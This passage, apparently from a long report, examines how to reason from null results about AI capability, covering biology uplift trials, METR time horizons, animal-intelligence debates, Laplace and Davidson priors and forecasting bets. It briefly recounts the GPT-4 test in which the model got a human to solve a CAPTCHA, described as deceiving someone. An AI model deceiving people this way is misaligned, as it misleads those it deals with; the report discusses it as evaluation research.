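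Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Someone who initially thought an effect of that size and no effect were equally likely should have lowered their probability of the effect only to about 40% after a nonsignificant result.

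The other results mostly favoured the group with models. In that group, 69% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without models, and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

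To claim that a model makes no important difference, researchers need a different test, called an *equivalence test*. They first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out larger effects in either direction. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one for each direction. For safety, the important test is the one that checks whether the model could be helping by more than the chosen amount.

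In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with models succeeded at the core tasks 0.79 times as often as people without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This rules out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that matters, but it doesn't rule out a doubling. A fivefold increase would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to 33%, so anyone who uses that threshold should explain why a rise to 20% would be acceptable.

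*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), another trial, found a much larger effect on tasks done at a computer. Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about 4.2 and raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one virology test, the average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

The difference between the two trials is probably not just due to chance. If models had multiplied the odds of success by 4.2 in the laboratory, about 23% of people would have completed the core tasks. That is 3.4 times the rate without models and outside the trial's interval. The computer tasks were therefore a poor stand-in for laboratory work by novices. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

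The novices may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result applies to novices using the models of mid-2025, and both the models and people's skill at using them have changed since.

### Why the absence of attacks is weak evidence

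No catastrophe caused with AI's help is on record. Unless many people have tried to cause one, this is weak evidence that AI cannot help them do it.

Suppose a model would raise a group's chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack from 1% to 10%, and three groups have seriously tried with its help. The chance of no catastrophe would be 73%, compared with 97% if the model were useless to them. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that the model helps this much should therefore lower that probability only to 43% after seeing no catastrophe. If 50 groups had tried and none had succeeded, the probability would fall below 1%. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of how many groups have tried, but the number is probably small, because few people want to kill thousands of strangers and fewer still have the patience for a long technical project.

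Barnett and Thiergart suggest why the most capable attackers might not have used AI. While models were no better than human experts, a government with its own experts could pursue its goals directly, without the effort of eliciting capabilities from a model. That reason no longer applies once a model can do something the experts can't, or can do the same work far more cheaply. Years without an attack using weak models are therefore little evidence of what will happen in the next few years.

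An attack may also take longer to prepare than the model has been available. Police may have stopped some attempts without revealing that AI was involved. Refusals and monitoring may have stopped others, but a developer can't count those as evidence of inability, because the model may well have the capability that these safeguards kept people from using.

A lack of reported harm is more informative for crimes that many people attempt. Thousands of criminals attempt fraud every day, so it would be surprising if a widely available model had never helped any of them. The absence of a biological attack is much less surprising because few people attempt one.

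### Harder measurements and an earlier warning

By November 2026 testers were also having trouble measuring the best models at all. Cotra had described the problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR, where Cotra works, measures a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in about half of its attempts. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had succeeded at nearly everything in the test, which contained few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long some of those would take a person.

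An inability argument depends on the upper end of that interval. If a developer thought a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous, the estimate of 12 hours would not be enough to show safety, because the test would not have ruled out 40. As models approach the top of a test, the lower bound can stay useful long after the upper bound has become largely uninformative.

METR responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from their tests of public models that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

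Models did worse on tasks that depend on judgement than on coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures are evidence of a real weakness, but the strength of that evidence depends on the graders. It would be stronger if the same staff had rated human designs without knowing who wrote them and had found many of them useful. Training may also explain part of the gap, because developers can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can check.

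Anthropic stopped relying on the absence of a measured result. On 10 November it said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for the pace of AI research. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Zinner explains that the policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. The report on Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, is consistent with the filing because it covers only that model.

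There was good reason not to wait for an observed acceleration, because by the time test scores show one, the research that produced the tested models is over. Anthropic's first filing, on 26 October, warned that the company might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean towards thinking it had not. On 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

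Anthropic acted on a forecast, which gave it some of the margin that the fourth premise requires. Its policy is to respond to the threshold with closer recording of AI development work, more security research and regular checks of its models' alignment. But the filing doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much faster it expects progress to become, or when. METR says the redactions kept it from sharing forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic declared the threshold met too early or too late.

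## The opposite error: explaining away real failures

A developer deciding whether a model is safe has good reason to ask what a failed test might have missed. But some people ask this about every failure and accept no answer, so no test could persuade them that a model lacks an ability. That is as much a mistake as concluding that AI can't do something because nobody has seen it done.

### Three forms of the error

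Retesting a model can lower the estimate of its ability as well as raise it. Better prompts and scaffolds have often raised scores sharply without any change to the model, so it is understandable that some people blame every failure on poor elicitation. But Davis's rerun suggested that a better prompt had made GPT-3 look more able to spot nonsense than it was.

Others assume that AI could do any task nobody has tried. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) came close to testing this assumption. The benchmark consists of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), most of which had probably received little attention from mathematicians. Only one AI system, built for the purpose, had attempted them. Adamczewski gave them to three general-purpose models with a limit of $50 per conjecture. The best model solved an impressive 30%, but anyone who had expected AI to solve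 them all at that price would have been wrong about the rest.

It is also a mistake to treat one success that took a lot of human effort as a general ability. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, discusses a test in which GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. METR presented this as a model deceiving someone on its own. Mitchell, a critic whom Rushing cites, objected that GPT-4 had needed vigorous prompting and guidance, so the success belonged partly to the testers. The blogger nost (2021) makes a similar point in *larger language models may disappoint you*, that when a person has tried many prompts and kept the best, the score measures the person and the model together.

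Repeating the task helps distinguish an ability from a lucky run. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős Problem 74 in all six of its attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think, after a first look, that the disproofs contain three different arguments. A model that reaches the same result in several ways probably didn't get there by luck. But Astra left 63 problems on the list unsolved, and its attempts on the whole list cost about $44,000 for each of the five it solved. Astra can reliably solve two of these problems, which is much less than being able to solve hard Erdős problems in general.

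### How much effort would be enough?

In July 2021, nost observed that GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, did about as well on most tasks as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which is 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 had abilities that prompting did not bring out, or nearly all of its extra size was wasted. "No one knows," nost wrote, "and no amount of prompting can tell you." As long as nobody could name a better test, no result could count against the belief that GPT-3 had hidden abilities.

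By November nost had found a better test and added a correction. A paper from that March had described P-tuning, in which a training process, rather than a person, finds the prompt. P-tuning made GPT-style models competitive with BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tasks. If GPT-3 still did no better than BERT-Large after P-tuning, it would be hard to keep believing that it had hidden abilities. nost knew of no such results for very large models, so the question stayed open.

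The claim that "nobody tried hard enough" has the same weakness. There is always another prompt to try or a larger budget to spend, so no failure can refute the claim unless the person making it says how much effort would be enough. They might, for example, agree to accept a null result from five separate teams that had each spent $10,000 and fine-tuned the model.

Probability theory also limits how often anyone can use the excuse. A person's confidence that a model is capable, before a test, should equal the average of the confidence levels they expect to hold afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is. If a success would raise their confidence, a failure must lower it. Their confidence can stay the same only if they thought beforehand that even a capable model had no chance of succeeding.

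Several failures on weak tests can together be substantial evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose a model with the ability has only a 30% chance of passing each of five independent tests, and a model without it always fails. If a model fails all five, a 50% belief that it has the ability should fall to 14%.

The same arithmetic rules out explaining away every success. Rushing considers a rule meant to stop people from attributing minds too freely. In its simplest version, success at a task never raises the probability that an AI has a cognitive ability, but failure always lowers it. No consistent set of probabilities allows this. A more careful version counts behaviour as evidence only if the AI has some theoretical feature that real ability is supposed to require. Rushing argues that this version absurdly makes failing a task evidence that the AI has the feature.

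### Goldfish, pigeons and the null hypothesis

Psychologists who compare animal species had the same argument decades earlier. Edward Thorndike tested fish, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys, and suggested that all animals learn by the same processes. Most psychologists came to agree, but *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) called for more scrutiny of this assumption.

Some of the evidence came from experiments that cut an animal's reward. Rats that had run down an alley for 256 food pellets slowed abruptly when the experimenter cut the reward to 16, and became slower than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish whose reward fell from 40 worms to four did not slow. Bitterman suggested that rats form expectations, which can be disappointed, and that fish do not.

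But the difference might have come from the test. Perhaps the fish were less hungry, and nobody can make a fish and a rat equally hungry. Bitterman's solution was *systematic variation*, repeating the test at many levels of hunger. If one species fails at every level while another succeeds over a wide range, hunger probably doesn't explain the difference. The experimenter then varies other conditions, such as the type of reward and the response, until a difference in intellect is the only plausible explanation left. Researchers rarely used the method because it takes so long.

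Euan Macphail surveyed the research in 1982 and found no convincing evidence of any difference in intellect, of kind or degree, among vertebrates other than humans. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (1987), he argued that scientists should therefore adopt the null hypothesis that no such difference exists. Any failure on a task might have come from what he called contextual variables, such as perception, motivation or the movements the task required.

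Some striking cases supported Macphail. Pigeons had done worse than rats in a radial maze, where an animal has to remember which arms it has already visited for food. Macphail advised against concluding that pigeons had poor memories. Other researchers then made fairly small changes to the maze and the training, and their pigeons did as well as the rats in the earlier study. Bitterman's own later experiment also counted against his theory about expectations, because it showed that goldfish could learn to associate two stimuli, which the theory had ruled out.

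Several researchers replied alongside the article. Edmund Fantino called Macphail's hypothesis "almost inviolate in principle", because small details of a test matter so much that a defender can always blame a failure on one of them. Andreas Elepfandt pointed out that tests too poor to reveal differences also cannot show that there are none. Delius, in *Clever pigeons and another hypothesis*, accepted the null hypothesis as a working assumption but not as a conclusion. He compared Macphail's reasoning to the argument that cigarettes do not affect health because nobody has proved that they do.

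Bitterman replied that researchers had varied the conditions a good deal. Goldfish had failed to react to a smaller reward whether the food was pellets, live worms or liquid, and whether the experimenter measured swimming, striking a target or feeding. Toads and turtles gave similar results, while monkeys, chimpanzees and marsupials reacted as rats did. This pattern fitted the animals' family tree, which suggested that the reaction had evolved in an ancestor of birds and mammals. Bitterman also noted that there were two null hypotheses, that species do not differ and that goldfish lack the mechanism. Macphail could keep the first only by rejecting the second, which Bitterman thought had better support.

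Macphail replied to Fantino that it was logically possible to blame any difference on some unknown feature of the test, but that this was not what had generally happened. Usually, one study had reported a difference and a later one had eliminated it. He did accept that humans master language and other animals don't, and he could not imagine which feature of a test anyone would change to teach a dolphin differential calculus.

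This reply partly succeeds. Macphail's exception for humans shows that evidence could change his mind, and differences that disappear on retesting are a good reason to distrust the next reported difference. Even rats did not always react to a worse reward, so the test could miss a mechanism in an animal known to have it. But Macphail admitted that the variety of rewards tried with goldfish was a problem for his explanation, and he never gave a general rule for how many failures, under how wide a range of conditions, would be enough to show that an animal lacks a mechanism.

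The record Macphail relied on was also biased, because journals rarely published failures. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, describes giving rats 300 odd-one-out problems of five trials each. On second trials the rats did better than chance, so they could evidently see the objects and wanted the food. On first trials, where only the idea of oddness could have helped, they never beat chance. A journal rejected the study, and the editor and a reviewer mentioned its negative results.

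Macphail was more specific about this experiment. He suspected that rats found it easier to learn which object was rewarded than to notice which was the odd one out, so he proposed showing each set of objects only once. He said that if rats failed that version too, the case against them would be much stronger. AI optimists could likewise name the next test and say in advance what a failure would mean.

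Later evidence went against Macphail. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, argues that if unsuitable tests caused the differences between species, results should differ most between distant relatives. Yet great apes, parrots and crows all succeed at some tasks that each group's closer relatives fail. The review also agrees with Macphail that it is often impossible to tell why an animal failed, and adds that it is often impossible to vary every feature of a test.

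It recommends an easier baseline task as a positive control. New Caledonian crows did badly on a task in which a person moves food between hiding places, but the test was at fault, because they did about as well as great apes after practice at following human hands. But several mammals can keep track of food that they see moving between hiding places and still fail when the food moves inside a container. Because they pass the easier version, poor eyesight or lack of interest is a less likely explanation for their failure on the harder one.

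### Extra effort that did not help

Adamczewski tested AI with similar variations. The basic agent in OEIS Open was a simple loop in which a model could run commands, edit text and check its remaining budget. One variant added a large archive of mathematics papers. Another let the model delegate work to copies of itself, keep a lasting memory and maintain a to-do list. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each, neither variant changed accuracy.

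A much more elaborate system had also done worse. The DeepMind team that resolved nine Erdős problems had earlier run its agent on the same 492 conjectures. That agent evolves a population of partial proofs, has other models rank them, and sends individual steps to a specialised prover. It resolved 44 conjectures, while Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 in the simple loop at a similar cost per solution. The comparison also reflects a difference in models, because Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the model that wrote most of the DeepMind agent's proofs.

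These results are good evidence that a lack of papers or planning tools did not cause the models' failures on OEIS Open. They are weaker evidence about other problems. For almost half of the conjectures, the encyclopedia lists no links or references for the sequence, so there may have been little in the archive to find. With only 100 conjectures, a gain of a few points could also have gone unnoticed. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both additions for FrontierMath Erdős in case newer models could make better use of them.

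The share of conjectures solved rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau. Claude Fable 5 solved 44 of the 100 conjectures in the subset, and at least six of its solutions cost more than $50. One of these, which cost $56, disproved a 2013 conjecture about remainders by showing that it fails for the number 550,172.

An optimist can therefore say that a larger budget would solve more of the remaining conjectures, and can use the curve to estimate how much larger. If the trend continued, which nobody has tested, reaching 90% would take a limit of about $8 million per conjecture. "Nobody tried hard enough" would still be true in a sense, but few people who say it mean that much spending.

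The agents built on GPT-4 in 2023 are a better-known case. That spring two free programs, Auto-GPT and BabyAGI, put the model in a loop where it broke a goal into steps, carried one out and used the result to choose the next. Auto-GPT quickly became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and developers added memory, web search and separate stages for planning and checking. The agents could finish short tasks, but on long ones they tended to repeat themselves, lose track of the goal or build on an early mistake.

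The 2023 agents' shortcomings probably came mostly from the model. It was reasonable at the time to suspect the scaffolds, and better ones did later raise GPT-4's scores on short tasks. But METR, using its own agent software, put GPT-4's time horizon at only about five minutes, compared with about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 three years later. Newer models also succeed in loops as simple as the one in OEIS Open.

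This null result didn't cover fine-tuning, which hardly anyone outside OpenAI could do with GPT-4 in 2023. Training on long tasks might have improved the model a great deal.

Some sceptics concluded from these failures that language models could never carry out long tasks, and they were more wrong than the optimists. Because the developers had tried many scaffolds but essentially one model, their failures were good evidence about GPT-4 but poor evidence about its successors.

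### When a null result deserves weight

A null result deserves weight if a capable model would probably have succeeded and outsiders would have heard about it. This is most likely when separate people have tried really different methods, because repeated runs of one method share its flaws. At least one of those methods should have passed a positive control on a similar task. The score should also have stopped rising even as testers added every kind of effort they could think of. Somebody should have had a strong reason to succeed, since people without one tend to stop early. The testers should also have reported every attempt and its budget.

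Few null results meet all of these conditions:

| Condition | GPT-4 agents on long tasks, 2023 | Conjectures left unsolved in OEIS Open | 56 Erdős problems that Astra retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, independent attempts | many developers, one model | five models, similar software | two to five runs each, one model |
| Positive control | short errands | up to 44% of similar conjectures | five problems from the same list |
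| Score stopped rising | apparently | not with money | not with money |
| Strong incentive | yes | moderate | moderate |
| Full reporting | no | yes | yes |

Some of the conditions matter more than others. Without a positive control, a hundred varied attempts may all have failed for a reason unrelated to the model. A score that is still rising is a smaller problem, because the null result is still informative about the budget testers used. Poor reporting matters most when outsiders don't know whether anyone tried.

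Strong incentives can partly make up for poor reporting. In 2023 a developer whose agent could reliably do a week of office work would have had a strong reason to sell it, so the lack of such a product was some evidence that no such agent existed, even though few people published their failures. This inference doesn't work for tasks that nobody would profit from or boast about.

### P versus NP

As of December 2026, no person or machine has settled whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. For example, a school timetable is easy to check for clashes, but no known method is guaranteed to find a workable one quickly for a large school. If P equals NP, such a method exists. Stephen Cook posed the question in 1971,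 and most experts believe the two classes differ.

The human null result meets most of the conditions. Many people have worked on the problem separately for decades, and a solution has carried a $1 million prize since 2000. Mathematicians also know part of why they have failed. Since 1975 they have proved that several broad families of methods cannot settle the question by themselves. Many attempts therefore had no chance of working, and their failure is weak evidence about whether a proof exists.

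The AI null result is harder to judge. There appears to be no public record of how many serious attempts AI systems have made or what they cost. Many users have probably asked a chatbot the question, but those attempts rely on a few similar models and rarely involve much effort. There is also no score to plot against spending, since a yes-or-no problem is either solved or not. Laboratories could address this by reporting progress on weaker versions of the question.

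The Riemann hypothesis is a better positive control. It carried a prize of the same size, and Alpöge and Claude proved it in November, so AI can contribute to solving problems this hard. The proof doesn't show that the same approach would work on P versus NP, where mathematicians already know that many standard methods fail.

The incentives are also very strong, and a laboratory that had a proof would almost certainly announce it after checking it. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that the best internal system could settle the question within a budget its owner would accept. They are 90% sure that a serious attempt has taken place, and they think that, given such an attempt, a capable system would have a 70% chance of having produced an announced proof by now. The lack of an announcement should then lower their 20% to about 8%. If they gave only a 30% chance of a serious attempt, it should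 fall only to about 16%.

Either way, the estimate concerns the systems of late 2026 and the budgets that laboratories have been willing to spend. It is reasonable to guess that current systems cannot settle P versus NP, though the next model could make that guess out of date. Failures by today's systems are hardly evidence that no AI anyone ever builds could settle it. That claim would need a reason that applies to all of those systems, such as a proof that the standard axioms of mathematics leave the question undecided, which would stop human mathematicians too.

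## Forecasting tasks that few have tried

A forecast of whether AI will settle P versus NP by the end of 2028 has to consider whether AI can find a proof, whether a laboratory will set a model to work on the problem, and whether mathematicians will accept the proof by then. Forecasters often combine these judgments into one probability, which readers then take as an estimate of AI's ability.

### Three chances in one forecast

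The three quantities in the formula for an empty record can also give a forecast. Let p be the chance that a model can do the task, a the chance that somebody seriously tries before the deadline if a model can do it, and d the chance that such an attempt succeeds and is recognised in time. The chance of a recognised success by the deadline is p × a × d.

If p is 80%, a is 25% and d is 50%, the forecast is 10%. Someone who sees only the 10% may conclude that AI probably can't do the task, although the forecaster thinks it probably can. If a foundation then pays for a serious attempt, a rises to 100% and the forecast rises to 40%, even though no AI model has changed.

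Forecasters should estimate a assuming the capability exists, because laboratories are more likely to try things they expect to work. They should also decide whether p covers only current models or also those released before the deadline.

The wording of a question determines which of the three chances matter. The answer to "Could a current model do this with $1,000 and skilled help?" depends only on p, while the answer to "Will a laboratory announce that it has done this by December?" depends on all three. Some questions include conditions that have little to do with ability. In November 2021, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A public challenge for such systems required developers to open-source them before the contest. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world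 obstacle" and forecast only whether the technical capability would exist.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) recorded his own prediction and Eliezer Yudkowsky's. He later explained, on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, how different wording would have changed his prediction.

| What an AI has to do | Christiano's probability |
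|---|---|
| Solve the hardest problem in a contest up to 2025, with a system built beforehand | 4% |
| Win gold in a contest up to 2025, with a system built beforehand | 8% |
| The same, but with until the end of 2025 to attempt that year's problems | about 10% |
| Reach a gold score on any past Olympiad, at any time | far higher, with no figure given |

The last wording gives developers many more chances, but it also allows systems that have seen the solutions in training. Christiano set a rule for companies that didn't reveal how long their systems had taken. If the design seemed to benefit from a lot of computing, he would assume that the system had exceeded the 4.5 hours allowed each day. Yudkowsky could therefore have lost the bet even if a system had solved the problems in time, because the company hadn't disclosed how long it took.

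### Counting only the time at risk

Suppose a hospital has owned 100 pacemakers for ten years but has kept 95 of them in a cupboard, and none has failed. The hospital has seen 50 years of faultless service, not 1,000, because only five pacemakers were in use. Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last before some event, counts a case only while it is *at risk*, meaning that the event could happen to it and someone would record it.

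If nobody has ever given an AI a particular task, the observed success rate is zero successes divided by zero attempts, which is undefined. People who treat it as zero are counting years without attempts as failures.

Forecasters can count units of effort on a task. A unit might be a week of skilled work with a current model and $5,000 of computing. Attempts with much older models should count for less, just as an old pacemaker's service record is only weak evidence about a new design.

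The reason nobody tried may still matter. If specialists looked at the task and thought it hopeless, their opinion is some evidence that it is hard and should lower p. If nobody thought to try, there is no such evidence. Either way, another year without an attempt does not count as a failure.

### Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident a person should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen on every day so far. His rule assumes that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To get the chance that the next m trials all fail, multiply

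(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m/(n + m + 1).

If people have talked about a task for 40 years and no computer has done it, counting each year as a failed trial gives a chance of 1/42, or 2.4%, that a computer will do it next year. But if people put only two units of real effort into the task in that time and plan to put in two more next year, the same rule gives 2/5, or 40%.

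The 40% avoids the mistake of counting idle years, but it may still be a poor forecast because it relies heavily on Laplace's starting assumption, which gives any task a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Before any trials, the forecast also depends on how long a trial is. If a trial is a year, the chance of success in the first year is 1/2, but if a trial is a month, it is 12/13, or 92%. After 40 years of failures, both units give a 2.4% chance of success in the next year. The rule is therefore least reliable for tasks with few attempts.

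### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson (2021) faced this problem when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, counts as a failed trial, there were 64 failures by 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. But in 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten.

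Davidson kept the method but replaced the 50% with a *first-trial probability* that the forecaster chooses. The forecaster also decides when failures begin to count (the *regime start-time*), to exclude years before any serious research, and what counts as one trial (the *trial definition*). The number of *virtual successes*, also chosen by the forecaster, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Davidson found that the choice among reasonable values for this number made little difference.

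Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/X, Davidson's version works as if they had seen one success in X trials. After n real failures the chance for the next trial is 1/(n + X), and the chance of at least one success in the next m is

m/(n + m + X − 1).

Setting X to 2 gives Laplace's rule again. If X is 300, the chance of success in the 16 years left after 64 failures is 16/379, or about 4%.

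To choose X, Davidson looked at how often comparable efforts had succeeded. One of his comparison groups was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and another was technologies that transformed work and society. He favoured a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 per year. He also tried counting trials as percentage increases in the total work done by researchers, or in the computing used to develop the largest AI systems. His chances of AGI by 2036 were:

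| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The estimates based on researchers and computing are higher because Davidson expected both to grow quickly, so the same 16 years would contain more trials. He combined the methods, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and arrived at an estimate of 8%, though he thought anything from 1% to 18% was plausible.

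He also concluded that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence against building it soon. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 364. To justify a much lower forecast, someone would need to have believed in 1956 that AGI would take many centuries.

The first-trial probability matters even more for a task that few have tried. Take the earlier example, with two failed units of effort and two to come. If X is 2, the chance of success is 40%. If X is 20, it is 9%, and if X is 100, it is 2%. With the same number of attempts in each case, the forecast depends almost entirely on how difficult the forecaster thinks the task is. A sceptic can thus accept that idle years don't count and still give a low forecast, but has to defend it on other grounds.

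A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's guide to the report, called the method useless. The commenter thought that there was no clear first trial, that even if there were one it would have no sensible probability, and that it would be unrelated to the success of later trials. The first objection is fair for AGI, since nobody can say which project in 1956 was the first try, but it is weaker for a narrow task, where the first serious attempt can be dated.

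The complaint about later trials applies to narrow tasks too, because people learn from failures and models improve, so the chance of success doesn't stay fixed from one attempt to the next. Davidson replies to such objections that research need not literally consist of trials. The method produces a spread of beliefs about how much total effort success will take, and he argues that another way of producing that spread would give similar answers from the same inputs. When he required several separate goals to be met, the chance of success in the early decades fell, but the estimate for 2036 barely changed.

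That defence supports the shape of the estimate but does little to support the inputs, which Davidson admits are highly subjective. He also deliberately left out most of what people know about AI, asking what someone isolated since 1956 should believe if they had heard only how much research had taken place and that AGI did not exist yet. A forecaster who has used a model from 2026 knows much more.

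### How some forecasts turned out

Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction market on the question should resolve to yes.

The gold medal is only weak evidence about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano forecasts better. Both thought gold unlikely, though Yudkowsky gave it about twice the probability that Christiano did. If there had been no gold medal, the result would have favored Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. Some other forecasts were closer at the time. In early 2022 one trader reported betting the market down from 58% to 40%, and considered betting against gold a bargain even at 40%.

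Yudkowsky was also lucky. Five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad were of moderate difficulty or easier, and Epoch AI found only one other Olympiad since 2000 with at least five such problems. Christiano had been more confident that AI would fail on the hardest problem, and neither company's system solved the sixth problem in 2025.

Christiano's account of his mistake is more useful than the score. At first he thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. Then he looked at old problems and at the scores needed for a medal, and within a week he raised his estimate a lot, although AI hadn't changed. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, called this a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He suspected that he then kept his final estimate too low because he wanted to be consistent. But he attributed most of the surprise to AI's public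 progress in mathematics, which had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected.

He also noted in 2022 that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. Such a field can progress very quickly once laboratories take an interest, so the lack of past progress is a poor reason for confidence in either direction.

Specialists in biology made a larger error in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about fixing problems with laboratory experiments until after 2030. When the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio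 gave the test to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it matched that team.

The result came within months of the survey, so the participants' forecast may have been right for the models they knew but not for the next one. Either way, they would have kept believing it if nobody had run the test. The institute thought models had probably also reached another listed ability, answering long written questions about biological threats.

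The mistake also affected their estimates of danger. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. By their own reasoning, their baseline estimate should have been about five times as high.

Forecasters can overestimate what models can do, too. The institute also asked for predictions about the laboratory trial in which novices with models did no better than others at the core virus-making tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity and virology. Most participants in the forecasting study slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the results. A written test and eight weeks in a laboratory measure different things. A forecaster who raised every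 estimate after the first surprise would have predicted the trial's results poorly.

### Why had models made no discoveries?

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the Dwarkesh Podcast why language models had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery, even though they had memorised almost all human knowledge. Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two different things caused the same symptom, and so find a cure.

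Amodei answered that the models were not yet skilled enough, though he expected this to change as they grew. He admitted he couldn't really explain why their enormous knowledge hadn't made up for their lack of skill. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) recalls a different answer from the same year as Amodei's, a quip that models had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them". By February 2025 the blog described this as less clear.

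Amodei's answer was that p was low, while the quip was that a was low. The absence of discoveries was consistent with both, because nobody knew how many serious attempts there had been. Later events favour Amodei's answer for the models of 2023. Patel remembers them as unable to add four-digit numbers reliably, and asking such a model about a thousand open problems would probably have produced only bad proofs. But the later discoveries in mathematics needed both better models and people who gave them long lists of problems, so progress looked faster than it would have from better models alone.

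In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. One of the main reasons for the change is mathematics, where people had explained away each success until the next one came. When AI began to solve open Erdős problems, for instance, people said that perhaps no human had tried those problems. Then OpenAI's system obtained its Navier–Stokes result in 88 hours.

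Specialists who checked the early solutions found that the explanation about Erdős problems was largely correct. Although it was a good reason not to call those problems hard, it didn't justify expecting AI to fail on harder ones, because a run of easy successes doesn't show where the limit is.

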